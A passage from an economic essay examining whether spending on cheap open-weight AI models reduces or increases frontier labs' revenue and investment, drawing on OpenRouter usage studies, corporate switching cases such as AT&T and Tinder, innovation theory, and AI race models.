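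Fradkin's figures for the whole marketplace show that total spending can grow even as customers move to cheaper models. Daily spending rose from about $85,000 to $200,000 while tokens rose fivefold, so spending per million tokens fell from roughly $1.70 to 80 cents. Because he valued all the tokens at April's prices, price cuts can't explain the fall. Customers must have shifted towards cheaper or free models.

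He also found that apps often use several models. In the coding apps Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, but DeepSeek's models also had substantial use. This doesn't show that individual customers divide their work among models, since different users of an app can choose different models.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that replaced Fradkin's first one, added firm-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. More than half of the firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the others gave over 90% of their use to a single model, which looks more like trying out alternatives than dividing work among models. The Azure records end in June 2025 and mainly cover OpenAI's models, so if a firm bought GPT from Microsoft and ran Qwen somewhere else, they would not show its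 use of Qwen.

### What a price cut does to total spending

Whether a price cut reduces a lab's revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If elasticity is above 1, use rises enough that customers spend more in total, and if it is below 1, they spend less.

Staff at OpenRouter and one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz, studied more than 100 trillion tokens of use in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). They plotted each model's price against its total use and found an almost flat line. A 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. Taken at face value, this would mean that when a lab cuts its price, its revenue falls by nearly the same percentage.

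The figure compares different models, though, and better models usually cost more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $1.96 per million tokens and was used roughly 9,000 times as much as a small Qwen model that cost 5 cents. Customers chose Claude because it was far more capable, so the comparison doesn't show what they would have done if Anthropic had changed its price.

Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model, where the quality is nearly the same. They found an elasticity of 1.1. That figure is too high for the market as a whole, because a host that cuts its price also takes customers from other hosts. Some of the response also came from OpenRouter's software, which sends more requests to cheaper hosts, rather than from customers. The researchers conclude that total spending on AI probably falls when prices do, at least in the short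 run. Over several years it could rise, as firms build new products that are only viable when AI is cheap.

They also found that falling prices may not hurt the labs much, because customers switched to better models instead of keeping the savings. During 2025 the price of any given level of ability fell steeply, but the average price customers paid per token hardly changed. The model behind the median token scored 0.30 in January and 0.44 at the end of the year on an ability index that runs from 0 to 1.

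### Why many tokens can bring little money

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tracked OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. In one September week, Anthropic's models took in $2.7 million, while DeepSeek's, the highest-earning open models, took in $76,000.

Price explains most of the difference. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones 23 cents, or about 87% less, according to Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* If open models cost a fraction *c* of the closed price and process a share *t* of all tokens, their share of spending is

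*ct* / (*ct* + 1 − *t*).

The table sets *c* at 0.13.

| Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|
| 7% | 1% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 40% | 8% |
| 56% | 14% |
| 69% | 22% |
| 90% | 54% |

Open models could therefore process more than two thirds of all tokens and still receive less than a quarter of the money.

Open models' share of spending only measures what the companies that host them earn. The labs may have lost much more than that, or almost nothing. Suppose open models process 20 of every 100 tokens. If customers would otherwise have bought all 20 from closed labs at the labs' prices, the labs' revenue is 20% lower than it would have been, even though the hosts collect only 3% of current spending. If they would otherwise have bought none of those tokens, the labs have lost nothing.

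The labs' estimated loss differs widely between the two elasticities. Closed models cost about 7.7 times as much as open ones. With an elasticity of 0.06, customers would still have bought 88% of those 20 tokens at the closed price, so the labs' loss would be 18% of their revenue. With an elasticity of 1.1, customers would have bought only 11% of them, and the loss would be about 3%. Neither elasticity is meant for such a large price difference, so the true loss could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

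The way people used open models in 2025 suggests a smaller loss. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of open-model use was role-play and storytelling, while programming and technology made up over 80% of Claude's use. Someone who chats with a fictional character for hours on a DeepSeek model probably wouldn't pay Anthropic's prices to do it. A firm that moves its coding from Claude to Kimi is a much clearer loss to Anthropic.

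Nagle and Yue also estimated how much customers could save by switching. They looked for cases where someone used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and did better on benchmarks, and calculated what the open model would have cost. On OpenRouter alone, customers would have saved $104 million to $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of what they spent. When they scaled this up to a $35.1 billion market, their preferred estimate of the savings was $24.8 billion. The labs would lose more than customers saved, because customers would still pay the open models' hosts.

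The $24.8 billion is an estimate of what could happen under ideal conditions. OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market, and benchmarks don't measure how reliable a model is in a particular firm's software. Nagle told Eastwood that companies build "a whole ecosystem" around a closed model, and the estimate leaves out the cost of rebuilding it. It also assumes that labs would keep their prices unchanged while losing most of their revenue, though cutting prices would surely win back some customers.

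Researchers disagree about what share of OpenRouter's tokens went to open models in 2025. Nagle and Yue put it at between 15% and 30% from May to September. Demirer and colleagues report that it rose from 25% in January to 45% in August, though elsewhere in the paper they say it stayed below 30%. Aubakirova and colleagues put it at about a third late in the year. The estimates may differ partly because the researchers classify different models as open or count free use differently.

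According to Demirer and colleagues, the share fell back to 25% by December because of popular closed models from xAI, especially the cheap Grok Code Fast 1. Yet they found no immediate drop in the use of other models when Grok arrived. Both can be true because a model can lose share in a growing market without losing customers. Free access also distorts the shares. In late 2025, xAI gave one of its models away through some consumer apps, which added tokens to its total but no revenue.

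### AT&T and model routing

Companies moved towards open-weight models much faster in 2026. On Vercel's AI Gateway, another service that connects developers to many models, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The figures come from 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese article based on Financial Times reporting. If open models were 87% cheaper there too, their share of spending would have risen from about 1% to 14%. Closed models' share of tokens fell from 93% to 44%, but they may well have processed more tokens than before if Vercel's total traffic more than doubled in those eight months.

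Spending records suggest a more modest shift. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), the lead economist at Ramp, which handles business expenses, described the growth of spending on open-weight models as "marginal but meaningful". An engineer at the consultancy PwC said clients talked about open models constantly but weren't yet using them at scale. These accounts are compatible with Vercel's numbers, because Vercel counts tokens rather than dollars.

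AT&T, the American telephone company, is the best-documented case of a large company switching to open models. They made up 20% of its AI use in May 2026 and 40% by September, according to *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026). Over a longer period, AT&T's total use grew from 8 billion to 45 billion tokens a day, according to Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy*. A 40% open share of that would leave closed models with about 27 billion tokens a day, more than three times AT&T's entire earlier use. AT&T aims to raise the open share to as much as 70%. At today's volume, closed models would then still process 13.5 billion tokens a day, more than the original 8 billion.

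These figures are rough, because some reports give the 40% as a share of employees' queries and others as a share of tokens or workloads. But they fit AT&T's stated plan to keep its staff's bill for the two labs' models from growing over the next few years, according to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*. The labs would keep AT&T's current payments but lose the growth they might have expected from it.

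Those payments are also small compared with the labs' revenue. At the 2025 average of $1.86 per million tokens, buying all 45 billion tokens a day from closed models would cost about $31 million a year, or 0.04% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October.

AT&T saves money through model routing, sending each task to a cheap or an expensive model depending on its difficulty. It moves older uses of AI to open models and keeps closed ones for work that needs them. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* reports that the open models include Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. AT&T is not using DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models while it assesses the risks. Mark Austin, a vice president in its data office, says open models have generally been six to ten months behind the frontier but are now at least as good as older models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

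After AT&T adopted a router from LiteLLM, the cost of some advanced tasks, such as coding, fell by as much as 56%, while quality fell by 2%, Austin said in an interview quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Suppose the router chooses a model for each task in advance, and the open model costs 87% less than the labs' models. To save 56%, the router would have to send about 64% of the work to the open model. For every $100 AT&T used to pay the labs for these tasks, it would now pay them $36, pay about $8 for the open model and keep $56.

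Some routers instead try the cheap model first and pass the task on only if the answer fails a check. The firm pays 13% of the original price for every task, plus the full price for each one that fails. If 31% fail, the total is 44% of the old bill, the same 56% saving. The labs receive $31 of every $100 the firm used to spend. This method works well for code, since software can test whether a program runs, but it is much harder to use for a legal opinion.

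A router also has to account for caching. When a model has processed a long conversation, its provider usually charges much less to reuse that text than to read it for the first time. Imagine a 200,000-token conversation that needs a 1,000-token reply. Suppose an expensive model charges $8 per million tokens for new input, 80 cents for cached input and $40 for output, while an open model charges $1 for input and $4 for output but has to read the whole conversation from scratch. The reply costs about 20 cents on either model, so switching mid-conversation saves nothing. AT&T's router accounts for caching, which probably keeps some long jobs on closed models even when an open one could finish them.

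### Tinder and other firms

At the start of 2026, the dating app Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI that year. By July its spending had reached an annual rate of $10 million, and its technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, told the Financial Times that he did not want another tenfold increase. Tinder has started sending some user requests to open-weight models. If all of the $10 million was going to frontier labs and Tinder moved half of it to open-weight models, the labs would still receive $5 million a year, about five times what Tinder had first expected to spend.

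Kuruvila thinks today's frontier models are good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks. Once open models reach that level, Tinder would have little reason to pay more for those tasks. Moving them all to open models would bring its payments to the labs back to about $1 million.

Some firms choose open models for reasons other than price. The data-centre company Digital Realty built an internal chat system on open-weight models partly so that its customers' data would never reach an outside lab. Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly have won that work, so they didn't lose a sale. By contrast, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that Harvey, a legal AI company, spent so much on models that its gross margin fell to minus 50% by June. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3.

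A firm can also cut its bill without leaving the frontier labs. The Pragmatic Engineer reported that a typical AI agent job cost about 100 times as much on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as on DeepSeek or on OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna. A firm that moved from Opus to Luna would pay frontier labs about 99% less for the same work, nearly as large a cut as if it had moved to DeepSeek. The labs' combined revenue therefore depends far more on whether customers choose cheap models than on whether those models are open.

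### Price cuts and revenue in 2026

Cheap open models give labs a reason to cut prices. *How should AI be priced?*, an article from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a model in which customers who place little value on AI take the open alternative and those who value it most stay with the premium product. Customers in between are tempted to leave or split their work between the two, so a closed lab does best by lowering prices for them.

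Anthropic's recent prices fit this only loosely. Its top model became 20% cheaper in November, while Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less per token than Haiku 4.5. The largest cut was therefore at the cheap end, where open models compete most directly. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that customers who spoke at a San Francisco conference credited both open models and the labs' own cheaper releases with controlling their costs.

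Open models are unlikely to be the only cause of falling prices. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with each other, and OpenAI said it could cut prices in September because its models had become cheaper to run. If serving costs fall by the same percentage as prices, a lab earns less revenue from the same work but keeps the same percentage margin.

Anthropic estimated that lower prices cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its revenue grew 47%, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. If it had sold the same amount at the old prices, revenue would have grown 52%, to $17.6 billion. The real loss was probably smaller, because lower prices must have encouraged some customers to use more.

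The $600 million doesn't measure switching, however. It leaves out customers who left Anthropic altogether and firms like AT&T that gave most of their new work to open models. It also includes any price cuts Anthropic would have made without open rivals. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, down from $6.9 billion in the second. Switching to open models may have contributed to the slowdown, but so may a shortage of computing power or stronger competition from OpenAI.

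OpenAI's autumn sales look more like what a boycotter would hope for. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly. Reports in September had put annualised revenue at $70 billion, but that included the full value of sales through partners, so the difference doesn't mean that OpenAI lost $20 billion in sales.

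Even if revenue was flat, open models may not be the reason. OpenAI halved some of its prices in September, so customers would have had to use those models twice as much to keep revenue from them level. Estimates from Demirer and colleagues suggest that usage doesn't double within a few weeks of such a cut. Revenue from those models could therefore have fallen without any customers leaving, and growth elsewhere could have made up the difference. Some customers may also have moved to Anthropic, which would have kept their money in the frontier race. Monthly figures for OpenAI's token sales and prices would help separate the effect of the price cuts from that of customers leaving.

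## Do cheap open models slow frontier investment or speed it up?

Cheap open-weight models helped push down frontier labs' prices in 2026. The labs might respond by training better models sooner, because a lab can still charge a high price for a model that nobody else can match. A buyer who wants to slow the race would hope that they train fewer models instead.

### How a cheap rival changes a lab's plans

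Cheap open models could slow frontier investment by making new frontier models less profitable. Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months. Once an open-weight model offers similar abilities, the frontier lab has to cut its price or lose customers, so it has less time to recover its training costs. It expects less profit from its next model, and investors who were counting on that profit supply less money. The lab then buys fewer chips and trains a smaller model, or trains it later.

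Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, similarly wrote in July 2026 that open models may slow AI development because they hold down capital spending on AI, according to IT之家's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026). OpenAI would gain from fewer open rivals, though Ball says he supports open models until AI becomes too dangerous.

Cheap open models could speed up frontier investment because a lab can escape the resulting price cuts by getting ahead again. Open releases also let more companies compete, because they spread methods that other developers can use and let a company build on a finished model instead of paying to train one from scratch.

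A small calculation shows how either argument can be right. Suppose a lab's current model earns *O* a month while no cheap model matches it, and only *B* a month afterwards. A new model would cost *K* to train. It would earn *A* a month until an open model caught up *T* months later, and then *B* as well. Over *L* months without open rivals, training the new model adds

(*A* − *O*) × *L* − *K*

to the lab's profit. If open models already match the current model, training adds

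(*A* − *B*) × *T* − *K*.

The table uses invented numbers over twelve months, with *A* = $1.5 billion, *O* = $1.2 billion, *B* = $0.3 billion and *K* = $4 billion.

| Open rivals | Extra income from the new model | Gain after training costs | Lab's total income if it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6 billion | −$0.4 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Catch up after 4 months | $4.8 billion | $0.8 billion | $8.4 billion |
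| Catch up after 2 months | $2.4 billion | −$1.6 billion | $6.0 billion |

Without rivals, the lab keeps selling its old model. If rivals are four months behind, the old model earns so little that a new one is worth training. If they are two months behind, the new model doesn't stay ahead long enough to pay for itself. The lab's income falls by more than half in both cases with rivals, so even a lab that wants to train a new model may need investors to pay for it.

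Frontier labs also compete with each other. If OpenAI's latest model has already made Anthropic's old one hard to sell, open models add less pressure to replace it.

### The inverted U

Economists have studied the same trade-off in other industries. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found that innovation rises as competition increases, up to a point, and then falls.

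Their theory has two firms in each industry. When the firms are level, fierce competition leaves both with little profit, and each can earn much more by moving ahead. More competition therefore makes them do more research, which the economists call the escape-competition effect. When one firm is ahead, more competition discourages the other from catching up, because catching up would earn it little. This is the Schumpeterian effect, named after Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that firms innovate in the hope of monopoly profits.

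Let *c* be competition, from 0.5 when level firms collude fully to 1 when they compete away all their profit. Let *π* be the leader's profit and *h* the rate at which a follower catches up by copying, without doing any research. Each level firm's research effort is then

*n* = √(*h*² + 2*cπ*) − *h*,

and the follower's is

*m* = √(*h*² + *n*² + 2*π*) − *h* − *n*.

The next table works these out for *π* = 0.5. An advance means that one firm moves beyond the best existing technology.

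| Competition (*c*) | Copying (*h*) | Level firm's effort | Follower's effort | Advances per 100 periods | Research spending (second row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 39.3 | 87 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 40.2 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 39.5 | 109 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 42.4 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 30.6 | 18 |

The first three rows show the inverted U, which is shallow with these numbers. When competition is very fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to catch up, so the industry spends most of its time in that state.

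Open weights make copying easier, as in the last two rows. When copying is somewhat easier, firms spend 30% less on research, yet the technology advances about 6% faster because rivals spend more time at the same technological level. When copying is very easy, spending and progress both fall sharply. Lower investment in AI therefore would not necessarily slow the race.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep training when they are ahead, but the theory assumes that a leader stops doing research. It assumes this because each time the leader makes a new advance, the follower automatically copies the previous one.

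Aghion and colleagues studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994, in 17 industries. They counted the companies' patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and measured competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation followed an inverted U, peaking where margins were about 5% of sales, close to the middle of their sample. To check that competition was the cause, they used changes that governments had imposed, such as privatisations, and found the same curve. The curve was steeper in industries where firms had similar technology. They also found an inverted U when they measured research spending instead of patents, but they had too little data to rule out chance, so their evidence is weaker for investment than for innovation.

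Profit margins give conflicting evidence about where AI stands on this curve. Anthropic's small operating loss suggests extreme competition, but its much higher margin on serving customers suggests weak competition.

The gap between the firms is more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same price for their strongest models, and in September 2026 they released cheaper models within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). They are nearly level, so the theory predicts that more competition will make them do more research. Most open-weight developers are followers with thin margins, whom the theory predicts competition will discourage. Cheap open models are thus more likely to reduce the number of followers than to slow the leaders, unless copying becomes so quick that a lead is hardly worth having.

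### More competitors and shared knowledge

Competitors can also affect how much risk the winner takes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have different aims, and a number called enmity measures how bad each thinks a rival's success would be. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

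If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster with *n* teams and enmity *e* is

1 − *μ* / (*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* = 2 and maximum enmity, the risk is zero for two teams and 60% for five. If every team knows only its own capability, the same change raises the risk from 33% to 67%. If every team knows everyone's capability, it rises from 42% to 67%.

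Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% for two teams to 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

AI companies publish test scores, so today's race is closest to the case where every team knows the others' capabilities. In that case, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second-placed team. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026). By this reasoning, K3 gave the leader no new reason to cut corners, though Moonshot would give it one by later taking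 second place. The calculation assumes a single finish line and fixed capabilities, so it can't show whether competition raises investment.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines openness as developers promptly publishing their code, algorithms and ideas, which goes well beyond releasing weights. Bostrom distinguishes a rule that forces everyone to publish from one developer's choice to do so. Such a rule could reduce research spending by removing monopoly profits. But it would also reduce duplicated work, and companies would still have some reasons to do research, such as being first for a while or selling a related product. Bostrom couldn't say which effect would be larger.

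If one developer chooses to publish, its rivals keep most of their incentive to innovate and everyone can use the results. Bostrom thinks this probably speeds up progress, assuming the developer would otherwise have spent the lost profit on something unrelated to technology. He mentions an exception, a 2003 economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which free releases drive out so much commercial innovation that growth slows. So many companies now release weights voluntarily that the combined effect on profits may resemble that of a rule requiring them to.

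Bostrom expected a little extra openness to have only a modest effect on the pace of AI development. He worried more about how close rivals would be to the leading lab. Suppose a lab finishes a very powerful AI but needs six more months to make it controllable. If its rivals are less than six months behind, it has to give up the lead or skip the work. It faces the same choice if a safe version runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. Open-weight developers are about four months behind, close enough to overtake a lab that paused for six months, but other closed labs are closer still and would overtake it first. Open-weight developers probably mainly add to the number of companies that would have to agree to a pause. Bostrom also saw a benefit in openness, which makes it harder for a small group to control advanced AI alone.

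### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

Two DeepSeek releases gave investors a sudden reason to think strong AI might be cheap. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek said it had spent only $5.6 million developing its model, when American companies were spending billions. If good models needed so few chips, companies might buy fewer. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company on Wall Street, and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025). Shares in Meta, which was giving its own models away, were up that day when Fortune checked.

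Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that R1 was impressive and that OpenAI would bring some of its releases forward. InternetUA reports that technology shares soon recovered after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth billions.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $455.8 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Eastmoney's *一图看懂丨AI算力军备持续升温* (2026). They had spent about $250 billion in 2024, judging by figures in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), so spending rose by roughly 80% in the year R1 came out. Anthropic also completed a large funding round that September. The four companies had probably planned much of the spending before R1 appeared, and they might have spent even more without it. But such a large increase makes it unlikely that R1 slowed their spending much.

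### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Many people, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had thought a Chinese lab would need another six months to get so close to the best American models (Gordon, 2026, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*). The day after the announcement, shares in the chip manufacturer TSMC fell 7% and shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. The Nasdaq Composite lost 1.4% (Ji and Pedone, *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*). An index of chip companies lost about 10% over the week.

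Nvidia was down only 1.2% that afternoon. *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* reports that it lost almost $600 billion, which doesn't match such a small fall and is probably the figure from the DeepSeek selloff. Investors had good reason to worry less about Nvidia, because K3 needs a lot of hardware. An analyst told Ji and Pedone that running it well requires Nvidia systems costing $4 million to $6 million each.

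The fall had other causes besides K3. Chip shares were already dropping, and TNW's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* also lists poor results from Netflix, war in Iran and worries about interest rates. According to 卜's *Kimi K3再掀“DeepSeek时刻”？*, TSMC's plan to spend up to $64 billion in 2026 alarmed investors who already thought the industry was building too much.

The price war had also begun before K3. *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported that on 15 July, the day before K3 was announced, Altman signalled a 75% price cut to win back customers from Claude and cheap Chinese models. Anthropic released a powerful cheaper model the week after K3. Labs were also giving tokens away, and the head of Pylon, a software company, estimated that one supplier had given it $1.6 million worth that year. These responses lowered prices, but they don't show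 that any lab cancelled research.

Rich Privorotsky, a Goldman Sachs partner, warned that the era of expanding computing power might be ending. He thought larger models still worked better but K3 had shown other ways to win. The four big technology companies nevertheless raised their spending plans. In January they expected to invest at least $640 billion in 2026. By the end of July, two weeks after K3, they expected to invest $720 billion to $745 billion. In October the upper figure fell to $740 billion because Microsoft cut its forecast after its suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

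The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Companies order chips and buildings long before paying for them, so this spending mostly reflects decisions from before K3. Anthropic's share sale in November is better evidence, because investors had known about K3 for four months and still valued the company about 55% higher than in May.

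Neither release produced a visible slowdown in frontier investment. Whether they increased it is harder to show, because the labs were also racing each other and their sales were growing quickly. A slowdown could still come late and suddenly. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that cheap competition could leave big technology companies with huge bills before the revenue arrives and push the economy into recession. Long contracts keep spending high for a while after expectations fall, so settling the question may take several more years of data.

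### Lambert's forecasts

In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expects customers to keep paying for the best model when the work is hard. His main example is coding agents. A better agent gets noticeably more done, so people who depend on one won't settle for a model that is just good enough. Lambert would pay $2,000 a month for today's tools, a hundred times the price of a basic subscription. He forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each be worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion in five to ten years.

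He expects repetitive work to go to cheap open models. A firm sorting a million customer emails gains nothing from a model that can also prove theorems. In the earlier calculation, *B*, the income from a model that open rivals have matched, then falls towards zero, while *A*, the income from a model they can't match, stays high. The lab has less money overall but a stronger reason to spend it on the frontier. A buyer who moves routine work to an open model might therefore reduce a lab's income without changing what it tries to build.

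Chinese developers of open-weight models may be the first companies to run short of money. Lambert, who calls himself one of open models' biggest advocates, predicted in mid-2026 on Interconnects that these companies would have trouble raising funds "as soon as later this year", and that their models would show the effects three to nine months afterwards. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes an overcrowded market where only the most successful open models find users.

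The market reaction to K3 somewhat supports his forecast. Z.ai, whose GLM models compete with Kimi, lost almost 30% of its value in a day, a far larger fall than Nvidia's. The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs linked the falls at Z.ai and its rival MiniMax partly to doubts that any Chinese developer could stay ahead for long.

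Moonshot showed no sign of trouble. Its sales grew, and it released a stronger model in October. In November, Alibaba chose not to publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, perhaps because giving away its best model had become too expensive, but Alibaba has other large businesses to pay for AI. If funding ran out in December 2026, the first weaker models would appear between March and September 2027, based on Lambert's timing.

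### Do open models depend on the frontier?

Some open-weight developers may rely on the labs they undercut. Distilling a rival's model costs far less than discovering how to produce answers as good as that model's.

Ji and Pedone report that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba of distilling Claude on an industrial scale through thousands of unauthorised accounts. In January 2026, users noticed that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. That suggests it was trained on Claude's output, but Moonshot could have picked up some of that text from the public internet without a distillation campaign.

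Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, told Ji and Pedone that the concern was largely overblown, because distillation is common and makes up only a small part of training. American companies do it too, including Thinking Machines, which used answers from Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. Other researchers found real inventions in K3, including a way to process long texts with less memory.

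The dates also make it unlikely that K3 was mainly a copy of Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, and the US government interrupted some foreign users' access during that time. Moonshot could still have learned from older Claude models. Lambert thinks distillation probably explains much of how open models keep up but is becoming less important. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, and a stronger model's answers can't fully replace that practice.

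If open models depend on distilling frontier models, they can reduce the frontier labs' profits but can't replace their spending. Artzi describes such models as hitchhiking on the closed labs' spending. An open developer might match a $4 billion model for much less, but it would then have nothing stronger to learn from until someone paid for the next one. Losing revenue could slow the frontier labs and, some months later, the open developers that copy them.

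Labs can protect themselves by keeping their best models private for longer. Lambert expects them to delay selling other companies access to the models for use in their software, partly to prevent distillation. This would give a lab more time before rivals caught up, but it would earn less from the model while customers waited.

A buyer who takes money away from Anthropic is more likely to slow the race if Anthropic's accusations are true and Moonshot needs Claude to keep improving its models. If Moonshot can keep improving them without Claude, the buyer may only change which company leads.

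## Does demand for any AI raise the value of frontier capability?

A buyer who leaves Anthropic for an open-weight model takes revenue away from a frontier lab. But even a buyer who never pays a frontier lab may enlarge the market for the next frontier model, and labs base their spending on that model partly on what they expect it to earn. If this argument is right, running OLMo on a laptop still supports the race a little.

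The reply works only if using a cheaper model raises the sales that labs or their investors expect from future frontier models, and those higher expected sales lead them to invest more. Economists have good evidence from other industries that bigger markets attract more research. It is much less clear that cheap AI enlarges the market for frontier AI, though it could do so in four ways.

### Four ways demand could spread

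Larger orders could make chips and data centres cheaper or better. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. If that percentage is 20%, then 1% more output lowers costs by about 0.3%, for labs as well as everyone else. Video gamers similarly, though unintentionally, helped AI by paying for years of improvements in graphics cards. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues used two of these cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model that helped start the current AI boom. Showing that users of small models now have a similar effect would require evidence that computing became cheaper for labs because people outside them ordered more chips.

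Firms could also reorganise their work around AI and then upgrade with little effort. A company that processes invoices with an open model has already organised its records and connected its software to the model. If it routes tasks between several models, it may be able to add a frontier model by changing a setting. Gradient Flow's *Open Models Will Absorb Most of the AI Spend* advises firms to build software that lets them change models without rewriting their products. This is meant to help firms leave closed labs, but it also makes it easier to start using one. There would be good evidence for this mechanism if firms that started with open models later bought more frontier AI than similar firms that did not.

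Most firms haven't reorganised much yet. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow, and consisted mostly of subscriptions. A journal article quoted in the German newsletter post *KI ist anders* similarly describes the applications that turn models into usable products as "in their infancy" outside a few industries. This mechanism could therefore matter much more in a few years than it does now. It also depends on firms upgrading, so a firm that never buys frontier AI adds nothing to the labs' sales this way, however thoroughly it reorganises.

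Skills can spread further, because employees take them to their next job. Someone who learned to write clear instructions and check a model's answers on Qwen can do the same with Claude, so a firm that never upgrades may still train another firm's frontier users. Researchers could test whether employers buy more frontier AI after hiring people who learned on open models. Fradkin's OpenRouter data suggests that people need little time to adjust, since use of better models jumped when they were released and levelled off within a few weeks. Software may adapt less easily. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* notes that older models often keep their users even on OpenRouter, where switching is very easy, perhaps because testing a replacement is expensive.

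Finally, visible use could persuade investors and other firms that AI is worth paying for, but investors seem to respond less to growth in open-weight use than to growth in closed use. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026) used records of 380 trillion tokens from OpenRouter to measure how closely companies' share prices moved with growth in AI use. Shares that moved most closely with it later earned more, and buying them while betting against those that moved least closely returned 0.64% a week. The pattern was strong for closed models, paying and experienced users, and long prompts, but absent for open-weight models and casual use.

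A return of 0.64% a week is about 39% a year, which is unlikely to last, and OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens. The study also measures returns on companies' shares and doesn't directly measure how much money investors give the labs. But it is some evidence that investors care about frontier use in particular. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that bond yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed models were released, which also suggests that investors distinguish between the two. Other firms may as well. When AT&T talks about how much it saves with open models, its competitors may learn that they can spend less on frontier ones.

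### General-purpose technologies

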